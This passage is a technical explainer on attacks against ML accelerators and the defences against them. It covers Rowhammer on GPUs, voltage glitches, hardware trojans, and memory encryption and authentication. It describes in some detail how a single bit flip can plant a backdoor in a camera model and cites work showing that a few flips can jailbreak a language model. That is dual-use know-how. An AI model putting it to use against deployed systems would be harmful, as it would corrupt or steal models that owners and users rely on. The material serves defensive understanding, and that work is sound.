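Rakin, He and Fan introduced this method in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). They attacked the 93 million bits of weights in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. Flipping 13 bits chosen by their search reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They assumed that the attacker could flip any bit in memory, which real attackers usually can't.

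Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025) report in *PrisonBreak* that 25 or fewer targeted bit flips can also jailbreak a language model, making it answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

### A backdoor from one flip

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can plant a backdoor by flipping a bit. Suppose the camera ran in 16-bit floating point and a weight of 0.0625 connected one neuron in the second-last layer to the score for "empty". The weight's stored exponent is 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the middle bit gives 01111, or 15, which raises the weight to 1.

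On ordinary pictures the neuron outputs about 0.5, so it added 0.03 to the score for "empty" before the flip and now adds 0.5. That rarely changes which label scores highest. The attacker then computes a small pattern that makes this neuron output 20, much as they would compute an adversarial example. The pattern would have added 1.25 to the score before the flip but now adds 20, so the camera labels any picture containing it "empty".

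Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. According to the paper's subtitle, one bit flip is sufficient to insert a backdoor. The owner's accuracy tests would probably miss such a backdoor, as they would miss one learned from poisoned data. But comparing the weights in memory with those the developer released would reveal the change.

### Clock and voltage glitches

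A glitch corrupts a computation instead of a stored weight. A circuit has to finish each step before the next tick of the chip's clock. Suppose a multiplier needs 0.8 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every nanosecond. If an attacker makes one tick arrive 0.3 nanoseconds early, the chip stores the product before it is ready. A dip in the supply voltage has a similar effect because it slows the transistors. If the multiplier takes 30% longer, it needs 1.04 nanoseconds and misses an ordinary tick. The errors can be large because the top bits of a product, which depend on carries from the lower bits, often settle last.

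Lee and colleagues add that clock glitches can make a processor skip an instruction, and that lasers and precise electromagnetic pulses can flip bits inside a chip. A skipped instruction can matter more than a wrong multiplication result, particularly if it was part of a security check.

How much an attacker gains from an error depends on when it occurs. One wrong product in an early layer may have no noticeable effect among thousands of others. In the camera's last layer, which calculates the scores, an error of 128 in the sum for "empty" directly changes the score for that answer.

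A large GPU can be vulnerable too. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes a voltage glitch on Nvidia's GA100, the chip in the A100 data-centre GPU. Kate's card was a cryptocurrency-mining version with 8 GB of memory and many features disabled. The glitch let Kate write to the chip's fuses, which store permanent settings, and turn the card into the equivalent of an A100 with 80 GB. Kate wanted the disabled features and did not attack a model, but the experiment shows that an owner with physical access can use a momentary fault to make a lasting change.

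### Circuits hidden during manufacture

A hardware trojan lets an attacker cause errors on demand without later access to the device. According to Lee and colleagues, trojans can flip bits or rewire logic gates to produce faulty outputs. The risk has grown as chip designers buy more circuit blocks from other companies and send their designs to outside factories.

In the camera, a trojan could check the incoming pixels for eight particular values in a row and force the answer "empty" when they appear. Eight 8-bit values make a 64-bit trigger. A tester trying a billion random patterns a second would need about 585 years, on average, to set it off. A 32-bit trigger would take about four seconds, so an attacker has good reason to choose a long one. The trojan doesn't change the weights, so checking the memory would not reveal it.

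### Rowhammer on a GPU

To use Rowhammer, an attacker only needs permission to run a program on the machine, not physical access or a place in the supply chain. Each activation of a DRAM row drains a little charge from the rows next to it. The memory restores the charge in all its rows at regular intervals, but enough activations between two restorations can flip a bit in a neighboring row.

Researchers have known since 2014 that repeatedly activating rows of memory in ordinary computers can flip bits in nearby rows, an attack called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do this on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. A GPU takes four to five times as long as an ordinary processor to fetch data from memory, so one thread could not activate rows fast enough, and the researchers ran many in parallel. With error correction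 (ECC) off, they tested four of the card's memory banks, which work independently, for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. The same tests found none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

Only eight bits in half a gigabyte, or one in 537 million, are vulnerable, so the attacker cannot choose which bit to flip. But they can influence what the victim stores in a vulnerable bit. When two customers take turns using a GPU, the attacker can release the memory containing that bit just before the victim's program requests memory. A memory manager common in machine learning immediately reassigns the released memory to the victim.

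The team moved the victim's memory 50 times for each flip they tested, so that a different weight landed on the weak cell each time, and recorded the worst result. The models were image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights:

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
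| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The team tried four bit flips on the models, two in the top exponent bit and two in the fraction. A single flip in the top exponent bit lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. Flipping the fraction bit in the last column, which would turn 0.5 into about 0.53, hardly affected the models.

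Reporting the worst of 50 attempts slightly overstates how reliable a single attempt would be. After eight attempts the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average, and all 50 took about half an hour. The attacker did not need to know the weights. On models with 32-bit weights, no flip hit the top exponent bit, which limited the damage. Lin and colleagues did not attack 8-bit models, where one flip would probably do much less harm.

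### ECC

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising owners to switch on ECC, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC can repair flipped bits, but neither it nor any other defence in this section hides the weights, so a thief who reads the memory still gets a usable copy.

A small code shows how the repair works. Suppose the memory stores the four bits a, b, c and d with the values 0101, which is 5. It also stores three check bits:

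P = a XOR b XOR d = 0

Q = a XOR c XOR d = 1

R = b XOR c XOR d = 0

An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even. On reading the data, the memory controller recalculates the checks and compares them with the stored ones:

| Flipped bits | Checks that fail | Number of ones | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P and Q | odd | repairs a |
| a and b | Q and R | even | reports an error it cannot repair |
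| a, b and P | P, Q and R | odd | "repairs" d, which was correct |

Only a is part of P and Q but not R, so the first pattern identifies it. Two flips leave the number of ones even, which shows that a repair would be unsafe. Three flips change whether the number is odd or even, just as one flip does, so the controller treats them as a single error. In the last row, it changes a correct bit, reads 1000, or −8, instead of 5, and reports a successful correction.

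On the A6000, ECC uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. Lin and colleagues found that ECC also reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. These overheads are modest, but they are why many systems leave ECC off, and some cloud providers let customers disable it.

### GPUThor

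ECC stopped the 2025 attack because flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes. In August 2026 a team from the same university published an attack that causes thousands of times as many. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four of Nvidia's workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and hammered four banks on each for 24 hours per bank. The table shows what they found with ECC off:

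| Card | Flips per GB | Pairs of flips within 16 bytes | Triples within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The 2025 attack had produced 16 flips per GB on the A6000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, which is why a stronger attack defeats ECC so suddenly. If n flips fall at random among N blocks of 16 bytes, the expected number of pairs is about n²/(2N). The four banks of the A5000 contain 16.8 million blocks, and the team found 94,389 flips in them:

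94,389² / (2 × 16.8 million) ≈ 265

The actual number was 306. For the eight flips of 2025, the same formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance of a single pair.

Lin and colleagues could test the attack against working ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud whose provider does not let customers switch ECC on. On those three, they found bit flips close enough together to overwhelm ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) goes beyond these experiments in reporting that the attack gives control of the host computer on all four cards with ECC on.

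On the A6000 with ECC on, the team caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one an hour. They also caused one triple bit flip that ECC miscorrected without warning by flipping a fourth bit, as in the small code above.

Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the average at one large computing centre, the card is out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also replaces a damaged row with a spare after each detected error, and each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 used up the spares in one bank within 18 hours and flagged itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

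Besides stopping the card, the attack can give full control of the host computer. After detecting an error, the A6000 let running programs keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. Within that time, the team took over the host by corrupting the tables that record where each program's memory is. This worked only if the host's IOMMU, which limits the host memory a device can reach, was off. With the silent triple flip, it worked even with the IOMMU on. The preparation took about four days.

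Crashes are a greater concern for a model's owner than silently altered weights. On the A6000, crashes outnumbered the silent error 94 to 1, and a silent error harms a model only if it changes an important bit of a weight. The team did not test how much accuracy a model loses with ECC on.

### Which cards and memory types are at risk

The same patterns caused no flips on seven other kinds of GPU that Lin and colleagues tried, including the A10, the L4, the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X memory) and the A30 (HBM2 stacked memory). They tested only 1 GB of memory on each and suggest that some of these cards may need more sophisticated patterns. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia also said that nobody had observed flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested.

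The GPUThor team did not test any cards with GDDR7 or HBM3, which many newer GPUs use. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers behind other attacks in 2026 found bit flips in most of the 25 GDDR6 cards they tried but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. GDDR7 and HBM3 have ECC inside the memory chip, which hides single flips from both testers and users. A card that shows no flips may therefore still have flips that this ECC corrects, and a stronger attack could overwhelm this ECC too.

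Nvidia updated its advice in August. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, tells its members that Nvidia recommends keeping ECC on, switching on the IOMMU and checking that it works, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reconsidering which users share a GPU. Nvidia no longer presents ECC as a complete defence. The IOMMU protects the host's memory but not weights in the GPU's own memory.

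Monitoring the error counts adds little overhead and would reveal a careless attacker. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops. A stronger code such as Chipkill, which server makers designed to survive the failure of a whole memory chip, would correct more bit flips but use more memory and bandwidth.

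### Refreshing threatened rows

Memory can also prevent flips by refreshing a row when its neighbours are activated unusually often. The A6000's memory chips already do this, but the 2025 team found that they track only 16 rows per bank. An attacker can evade this defence by activating more rows than that, most of them decoys.

Activating decoy rows takes up the attacker's time. The team's synchronised attack could activate rows about 393,000 times per bank in the 23 milliseconds the memory took to refresh every row. The weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 activations of a neighbouring row. Spread evenly over 24 rows, the activations come to 16,384 each, which is enough, but over 32 rows they come to 12,288 each, just too few. An attacker who activates all rows equally therefore has to use between 17 and 31 rows, and succeeds only with the weakest cells.

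GPUThor avoids this limit by activating the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. GPUThor found that the memory performs protective refreshes only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long periods when nothing interferes with the attack. CyberInsider puts the resulting rate at about 110,000 activations per refresh period, almost nine times what the weakest cells can withstand.

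Two newer methods are more systematic. Refresh Management gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is busy. Per-Row Activation Counting keeps a counter for every row, so decoys no longer help an attacker. If the weakest cells flip after 12,300 activations, a cautious designer would refresh a row's neighbours before its count reaches half that number, because a row can be hammered from both sides.

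The limit has to fall as memory cells shrink, because fewer activations are then enough to flip a bit. The GPUHammer paper cites figures of 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the type used in phones. Lin and colleagues expect counting to work against GPUThor, but nobody has established how much overhead it would add on a GPU. Counting has to be built into the memory at the factory, so owners of existing GPUs cannot add it.

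Cloud providers can also use Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature to give each customer separate memory channels. An attacker then has no access to rows next to the victim's, so they can't hammer the victim's weights. This protection requires a card that supports the feature and a provider that uses it.

Refreshing memory prevents bit flips but cannot detect or repair one that happens anyway. It also protects only against Rowhammer, not against a laser aimed at the memory, a glitch in the processor or a hidden circuit.

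### Checksums on weights

A checksum can reveal changed weights, whatever caused the change. Suppose a group contains the weights 5, 12, −7 and 30, which add up to 40. If a bit flip turns 5 into −123, the sum becomes −88, and the chip can detect the mismatch when it loads the group.

An attacker who knows about the sum can make two flips that cancel. Turning 5 into −123 subtracts 128, and turning −7 into 121 adds 128, so the total is still 40. *RADAR* (2021) makes this harder by reversing the signs of some weights in a secret pattern before adding them. If the pattern reverses only the third weight, the original sum is 5 + 12 + 7 + 30, or 54, and the two flips change it to −202. RADAR also forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so nearby flips fall in different groups.

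RADAR stores only a two-bit signature of the sum. It divides the sum by 128, rounds down, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 4. Sums from 0 to 127 give 0, those from 128 to 255 give 1, and −202 gives 2. With groups of 512 weights, the camera's 25 million weights would need about 49,000 signatures, or 12 KB, which fits easily in its 2 MB of on-chip memory. The signatures must be stored where an attacker who can alter the weights cannot also alter them.

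When a signature does not match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. This discards 511 good weights to remove one bad one, but a few hundred zeros usually harm a network less than a single incorrect −123. If the camera still has an intact copy in flash, it can reload the group without losing any weights.

The checksum often misses small changes, because changing a weight from 5 to 4 rarely moves the sum past a multiple of 128. This is deliberate, since such changes do little harm. Two large flips can still cancel out if the secret pattern treats both weights alike, so an attacker who doesn't know the pattern has about an even chance with each pair. A short sum is also much easier to forge than a cryptographic authentication tag, and a checksum on stored weights does not cover the chip's calculations with them.

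### Checksums on matrix products

The same idea can protect the arithmetic. Most of a network's work is multiplying matrices, and a matrix product has a convenient property: the sum of the outputs equals the product of the column sums and the input. Take a layer with two neurons:

first output: 5x₁ + 2x₂

second output: −3x₁ + 4x₂

sum of outputs: 2x₁ + 6x₂

For the input (3, 1), the outputs are 17 and −5, which add up to 12. The last line gives 2 × 3 + 6 × 1, also 12. If a glitch turns 17 into 145, the outputs add up to 140 and the check fails.

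A second check can locate the error. The first output plus twice the second should equal −x₁ + 10x₂, which is 7 for this input, and the correct outputs give 17 + 2 × (−5) = 7. After the glitch, they give 145 − 10 = 135, so both checks are off by 128. If the second output had been wrong, the second check would be off by twice as much as the first, so the error must be in the first output. The chip subtracts 128 from that output to recover 17.

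Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. For a layer with 256 outputs, one check adds a 257th row to the matrix, which requires about 0.4% more multiplication. If the developer calculates the column sums in advance, the check also catches weights that change later. With 5 changed to −123, the outputs for (3, 1) would be −367 and −5, which add up to −372 instead of 12. But if the chip calculates the column sums from the altered weights, they agree with the wrong outputs and the check passes.

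Errors in several outputs can cancel out, and two checks can repair only one wrong output at a time. The checks must also tolerate floating-point rounding, so they can miss small errors. Steps other than matrix multiplication, such as ReLU and choosing the highest score, need their own protection. A trojan that replaces the final label after the last check would go undetected.

### Sensors for glitches

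A chip can detect the conditions that cause errors as well as the errors themselves. A glitch sensor can do this with the same kind of delay line that a malicious FPGA tenant uses to spy on a neighbour. If the signal normally passes through 40 delay elements between clock ticks but now passes through only 30, either the tick came early or the voltage dropped.

The sensor detects a glitch but does not repair the result, so the chip has to discard the calculation and either start again or shut down. An attacker who keeps causing glitches can therefore still stop the camera from producing results, even if they can no longer corrupt them.

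Supply voltage varies in normal use, particularly when thousands of multipliers start at once, so a sensitive sensor would raise false alarms. A less sensitive one could miss a glitch just strong enough to corrupt the slowest calculation on the chip. A laser pulse that affects a small spot far from any sensor may also go undetected, so designers spread several sensors over the chip, which takes up more area. Sensors on the accelerator cannot detect bit flips in off-chip memory, and they may miss a hidden circuit because it need not disturb the clock or voltage.

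### Training a model to tolerate flips

A developer who cannot change the chip can make the model less sensitive to bit flips, for example by restricting the values its weights can take. If every weight is either 1 or −1, one flip changes a weight by 2. In a neuron with 1,000 such weights and inputs of 1, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 32, so a flip changes it by about 6%. With 8-bit weights of magnitude 5, flipping a top bit changes the sum by about 80%. But one-bit weights usually make a network less accurate, especially at difficult tasks.

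The developer can also limit what each neuron may output. If no neuron exceeds 20 in ordinary use, capping every output at 20 keeps a corrupted weight of 32,768 from sending huge values to the later layers. The developer can also flip random bits during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one weight. However, random flips rarely resemble a targeted attack, and an attacker who knows the final weights can rerun the gradient search to look for remaining vulnerabilities.

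Tolerance does not detect or repair flipped bits, so the wrong weights stay in memory. Its value depends on how many flips the attacker can cause. Requiring several hundred flips instead of 13 would make the attack hopeless at the 2025 rate of one weak bit in 537 million. On the A5000 with ECC off, GPUThor can flip about one bit in 23,000. At that rate, a 200-million-bit model the size of the camera's would have about 8,800 weak bits, though most would be in places that don't help the attacker. Tolerance works much better with ECC, which corrects all the isolated flips and leaves the attacker only the rare pairs and triples.

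### Looking for hidden circuits

Training cannot protect a model from a trojan that overwrites its answer, so the trojan circuit itself has to be found. Random tests are unlikely to activate a trojan with a long trigger, such as the 64-bit pattern that would take 585 years to find. Testers can improve their chances by focusing on parts of the chip that rarely switch in normal operation, because a trojan designer would hide the trigger there.

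Defenders can also compare the chip's power use or timing with that of a chip they trust. Even an idle trojan draws a little current, but a trojan of 100 gates on a chip with ten million adds only 0.001%, and the natural variation between two trojan-free chips can easily be larger. The method also requires a trojan-free chip for comparison, and none exists if the trojan was already in a circuit block that the designer bought.

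The most thorough way to examine a chip is to remove its layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the pictures with the design. Lee and colleagues note that this can reveal a chip's entire layout. But it destroys the chip, so a company can inspect only samples and must assume the rest are identical. The comparison reveals circuits added at the factory but not those already in the design.

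Inspection before sale can miss a lot, so some designers also monitor chips in use. Rahaman and colleagues recommend performance counters that record how a network normally runs and flag departures from it, which suits small devices because the counters add little overhead. The counters would clearly reveal a trojan that drains the battery or stalls the accelerator, but they might miss one that changes a single label without changing the number or order of operations. Running the same image on a chip from another manufacturer would be a better way to catch that kind of trojan, but the owner would need to keep both chips running so that the second also processes the images that contain the trigger.

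## Encrypting and authenticating the accelerator's memory

The defences against bit flips leave the weights readable. An accelerator can guard against both theft and tampering by encrypting the data it writes to off-chip memory and storing an authentication tag with each block. This adds computation and traffic to every transfer, and many accelerators already spend much of their time waiting for memory.

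### From memory to multiplier

When the security camera starts up, its accelerator picks two new secret keys, one for encryption and one for tags, and keeps both on the chip. It then writes the model to DRAM in encrypted form. Suppose it later needs a 512-byte block of weights. It requests the block and its 8-byte tag. While it waits, it applies AES, a standard cipher, to the block's address and a version number that changes whenever the chip writes new data there. The result is a pad, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. When the block arrives, the chip combines it with the pad by XOR to recover the weights:

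weights = ciphertext XOR AES(encryption key; address, version)

AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so the block needs 32 runs, each with its own address. The chip also recalculates the tag with a keyed hash, a function that condenses data into a short value:

tag = H(tag key; ciphertext, address, version)

If this matches the tag from DRAM, the block is genuine and the multipliers can use it.

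This way of encrypting is called counter mode. In *MGX*, a design for protected accelerators, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) explain that counter mode hides the delay of AES. The pad doesn't depend on the data, so the chip can prepare it before the data arrives.

For one weight of 5, the calculation might look like this:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weight | 00000101 |
| Pad | 10110010 |
| Stored in DRAM | 10110111 |

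A thief who freezes the memory or taps the bus gets only the encrypted byte, 10110111. Without the pad, that byte could stand for any of the 256 possible weights.

### Encryption without tags

Encryption alone does not stop tampering. If an attacker flips the top bit in DRAM, the stored value becomes 00110111, and the chip decrypts it to

00110111 XOR 10110010 = 10000101

which is −123. The same flip in unencrypted memory would have had the same effect. An attacker who knows the weight, perhaps because the model is public, can even choose the new value. Flipping the second, third and last bits of the ciphertext turns 5 into 100.

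Block-wise modes such as XTS, common in disk encryption, take away this control. They pass the data itself through the cipher in 16-byte pieces, so flipping one bit of ciphertext scrambles the whole piece. The attacker cannot choose the result, but it may still be harmful. If the weights are 8-bit, one flip turns 16 of them into random numbers between −128 and 127. In the earlier neuron with 1,000 inputs of 1 and weights of +5 or −5, the sum is typically about 158, and 16 random weights would typically move it by about 300.

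When a 16-bit floating-point model is encrypted with XTS, flipping one bit scrambles all eight weights in its block. About two times in three, at least one of those weights becomes an invalid number or reaches a magnitude of 8,192 or more. A Rowhammer attacker has to hit the top exponent bit to do this much damage to an unencrypted model, but under XTS any bit in the block is enough, including the low fraction bits that barely mattered in the 2025 tests. Using XTS without authentication tags may therefore make random flips more dangerous.

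### Tags without encryption

An attacker who changes a block and guesses a new 8-byte tag has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right. The tag also covers the address, so swapping two genuine blocks fails. Tags would also catch the triple bit flip that GPUThor got past ECC.

But a tag hides nothing, so a thief who copied unencrypted weights from the camera's memory could simply ignore the tags.

An authentication tag cannot repair a corrupted block, so the chip has to reload the block from flash or stop. ECC remains useful because it can repair single-bit flips before the chip checks the tag.

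### Replay and version numbers

Suppose an attacker with a probe on the camera's bus records the encrypted results of one layer, with their tags, while the room is empty. That night, with a burglar in view, the attacker sends the recorded blocks to the chip in place of the new ones. The blocks, tags and addresses are all genuine, so the chip can detect that the blocks are old only because it now expects a later version number.

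Version numbers also matter for secrecy. If the chip used the same pad twice at one address, first for 0 and then for 12, DRAM would hold 10110010 and later 10111110. An attacker could XOR the two, which cancels the pad and leaves 00001100, or 12. Zeros are common in networks that use ReLU, so an attacker could often recover values this way.

A general-purpose processor has too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so it keeps them in external memory. Hua and colleagues cite Intel's SGX enclaves, which store a 56-bit version for every 64 bytes of data, adding 11% to storage and traffic. An attacker could replay old versions along with old data, so the processor protects the versions with a Merkle tree, in which each entry authenticates a group of entries below it and the top entry stays on the chip. The camera's weights fill 390,625 blocks of 64 bytes. In groups of eight, these blocks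 need a tree with seven levels, and reading one block can require fetching entries from several levels. Caching recently checked entries helps less than usual, because an accelerator reads all its weights before returning to the same ones.

Tags also take up memory. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5%, or 3.1 MB for the camera's 25 MB of weights. A tag for every 512 bytes adds about 1.6%, or 0.4 MB. In Hua and colleagues' simulations, conventional protection with tags, versions and a tree increased memory traffic during inference by 36%.

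### Version numbers that stay on the chip

A processor that runs arbitrary programs has to record how often it has written each block, but an accelerator that runs a fixed network can work this out from its position in the schedule. MGX uses one version number for all the weights and changes it only when the owner loads or updates a model. For intermediate results, it can combine the number of the input with the number of the layer. When the camera writes the output of layer 7 for its thousandth image, the version is (1000, 7), and the chip can regenerate it when layer 8 reads the data.

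All the blocks in a layer can share a version because their addresses differ. The version increases by one each time a layer updates partial results it has already written. A two-bit code separates the versions of weights from those of intermediate results. The versions never leave the chip, so an attacker cannot replay them and the tree becomes unnecessary.

Hua and colleagues simulated a large accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and a small one similar to Samsung's. They also tested each of their two improvements separately:

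| Protection | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 24–32% |
| Versions generated on the chip, one tag per 64 bytes | 8–12% |
| Versions in memory, one tag per 512 bytes | 16–20% |
| Both improvements | 3–5% |

Recommendation models benefit less from large blocks. They look up small entries scattered through big tables, so MGX keeps one tag per 64 bytes for those tables.

These percentages depend heavily on the accelerator. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) described an earlier version of the design in *MgX*. That version slowed a simulated Xilinx accelerator by less than 1%, but conventional protection slowed inference on that accelerator by only 15%. In *GuardNN*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) built a prototype on an FPGA, where confidentiality protection slowed inference by about 3%. GuardNN's instruction set keeps data confidential even if the host computer sends malicious commands.

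TNPU, another design without a tree, gets the version numbers from the host processor. This can make the accelerator simpler, but its owner must also trust part of the host.

### Fitting blocks to tiles

Large blocks save memory only if the accelerator needs everything in them. An accelerator divides each layer's data into tiles small enough for its on-chip memory, and two layers often divide the same data differently. The accelerator needs the whole block to check its tag, so it also has to fetch any part of the block that lies outside the tile.

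Lee, Yan and colleagues, in *SecureLoop*, illustrate the problem with a grid 30 values wide and 30 high. One layer writes the grid as a single tile, and then the accelerator needs only the 20 columns on the right, or 600 values. With one byte per value and 8-byte tags, the extra traffic depends on what each tag covers:

| Values covered by one tag | Tags read | Unneeded values read | Extra bytes |
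|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value | 600 | 0 | 4,800 |
| 10 values in a row | 60 | 0 | 480 |
| A full row of 30 | 30 | 300 | 540 |
| The whole grid of 900 | 1 | 300 | 308 |
| 10 full columns, or 300 values | 2 | 0 | 16 |

Blocks of ten full columns work well because one of their edges lines up with the start of the second tile, so a block's shape can matter more than its size.

SecureLoop is a program that searches for such blocks when engineers design an accelerator. Simulating every memory access for every possible block would take too long, so SecureLoop uses modular arithmetic to count how many blocks overlap each tile. It then considers the layers together, because the fastest schedule for one layer may work badly for the next. It keeps the six best schedules for each layer and repeatedly swaps one at random. It accepts swaps that make the whole network faster, and occasionally a worse one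 to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre combination. Compared with using one tag per tile, the search made protected accelerators up to 33.2% faster.

Two designs from 2026 use the fixed schedule more directly. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) bases the block size on greatest common divisors, so tiles 30 and 20 values wide can both be split into blocks 10 values wide. The paper also distinguishes tags for a block, a tile, a layer and a whole model. Tags that cover more data take less memory overall, but the chip detects changes later.

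Seculor, the design in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, cuts the data wherever either layer has a tile boundary, then combines the tags of all the pieces by XOR into one tag per layer. With 4-bit tags, for example,

0110 XOR 1011 XOR 0001 = 1100

The order of the pieces does not affect the sum, so one layer can write them in one order and the next can read them in another. But each piece's tag must enter the sum exactly once, because adding it twice cancels it out.

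Seculor starts computing with decrypted data before checking it. It compares the combined tag at the end of each layer and discards the layer's results if the tag is wrong. In simulations, the design reduced tag traffic by 91.2% on average. Compared with using one tag per tile, it reduced running time by 24% for AlexNet, 51% for ResNet18 and 87% for MobileNetV2.

### When decryption is the bottleneck

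Even with well-chosen blocks, a protected accelerator cannot run faster than it can decrypt its data. *SecureLoop* tested a small accelerator with 168 arithmetic units and three compact encryption engines, one each for weights, inputs and outputs. Each engine processes 16 bytes every 11 clock cycles, so together they handle about 4.4 bytes per cycle, while the memory can deliver 64 bytes per cycle.

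| Network | Slowdown with one tag per tile | Slowdown with SecureLoop's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (first five layers) | 1.44 times | 1.39 times |
| ResNet18 | 2.37 times | 2.25 times |
| MobileNetV2 | 14.77 times | 9.86 times |

MobileNetV2 slows down the most because it does little arithmetic with each byte it fetches. Adding arithmetic units does not help when the existing ones are waiting for decrypted data.

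Faster engines help, but they take up space. Three engines, each processing 16 bytes per cycle, would need about 417,000 logic gates, or 35% of the logic in Eyeriss, a low-power accelerator. The three compact engines need about 5%. Lee and colleagues found that a designer can often do better by shrinking the on-chip memory to make room for a faster engine. They also note that earlier studies looked at large, power-hungry chips, on which the engines take up a much smaller share of the area. The few per cent reported for MGX may therefore be realistic for a data centre but too optimistic for a cheap camera.

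### Large language models

A language model reads most or all of its weights for each token it generates. With 7 billion 8-bit weights and 20 tokens a second, the chip has to decrypt 140 GB a second. An engine that processes 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz handles 16 GB a second, so the chip would need nine of them. At the energy per block listed in the *SecureLoop* paper, they would use about 2 watts, which is significant for a battery-powered device. A large GPU whose memory delivers 2,000 GB a second would need 125 such engines, which would use about 28 watts. In their survey of secure hardware, Lee and colleagues warn that adding engines to match faster memory takes considerable chip area and energy. Serving several users at once reduces the decryption needed per user, because the chip can decrypt a weight once and use it for all of them.

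The version numbers are easier to scale, and the weights still need only one. A language model also stores intermediate values for every token so far in a key-value cache. It normally writes each entry once, at a new address, so one version number per conversation would be enough under MGX's rules. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but those weights also need only one version number, because reading never changes it.

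Block boundaries are harder to plan. Seculor calculates them before the model runs, and the Seculor paper acknowledges that text of varying length would require adjustments during use. Its single tag per layer would also work poorly for a model that skips some of its weights, because the combined tag is correct only if the chip reads every piece. The Seculor paper tested only convolutional image classifiers. MGX's simulations included BERT, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it token by token.

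### Encrypting or shuffling only part of the model

*Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (Isakov, Bu and colleagues, 2018) proposed obfuscating the model instead of fully encrypting it, to save power on small devices. Later designs encrypt only the most important weights, so that a thief who copies the memory cannot run the network at close to its original accuracy.

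If the camera's maker encrypts 5% of the weights, the thief can still read 23.75 million of the 25 million and has to replace only 1.25 million. They can train the missing weights on their own pictures, or on the camera's outputs if those are visible. Encrypting only the last layer would be a particularly weak defence, because developers routinely retrain the last layer of an existing network for a new task. If the maker started from a public model, the thief can identify that model from the readable weights and fill the gaps with its original values.

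Testing the stolen network without its encrypted weights therefore overstates the protection. A better test would be to retrain the stolen network as an attacker could, then compare it with a network trained from scratch on the same data. If the stolen weights still save the attacker most of the data or computing time, the encryption has protected little of the model's value.

Other designs leave the weights readable but shuffle them and keep the order secret. The two neurons from the checksum example, for instance, compute 5x₁ + 2x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂. If the memory holds the two columns of weights in reverse order, a thief's copy computes 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 4x₁ − 3x₂. For the input (3, 1), it gives 11 and 9 instead of 17 and −5.

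Swapping whole rows or columns needs little hardware, but an attacker may not have to try all of the about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders of 256 columns. If the model was derived from a public one, each shuffled column probably still resembles its counterpart in the public model. The attacker could look for matches by comparing every column with every candidate, which takes 65,536 comparisons.

Lee and colleagues note that shuffling weights protects neither users' inputs nor the model's integrity, and that such low-overhead schemes often have no theoretical guarantee of security. Shuffling and partial encryption may be enough against a casual copier, but a maker with valuable weights has good reason to encrypt all of them.

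The survey also describes a tag that takes no extra memory and still works with encryption. The developer replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, which makes the number of ones in the weight even. The chip then encrypts the weights, including their parity bits. If it uses a block-wise cipher, changing one encrypted bit scrambles 16 weights, and all 16 pass the parity check only once in 65,536 attempts. This is far weaker protection than an 8-byte tag, and it would fail completely in counter mode, because an attacker could flip two bits of the same weight and leave its parity unchanged.

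### What remains exposed

Memory protection covers data only while it is outside the chip. It does not stop query extraction, adversarial inputs or backdoors learned during training.

Unless the accelerator also disguises its memory traffic, an observer can still work out the network's architecture. The 2020 MgX paper treats the architecture as public. Seculor's savings may even help an observer, since writing a single tag at the end of each layer could show where the layer ends.

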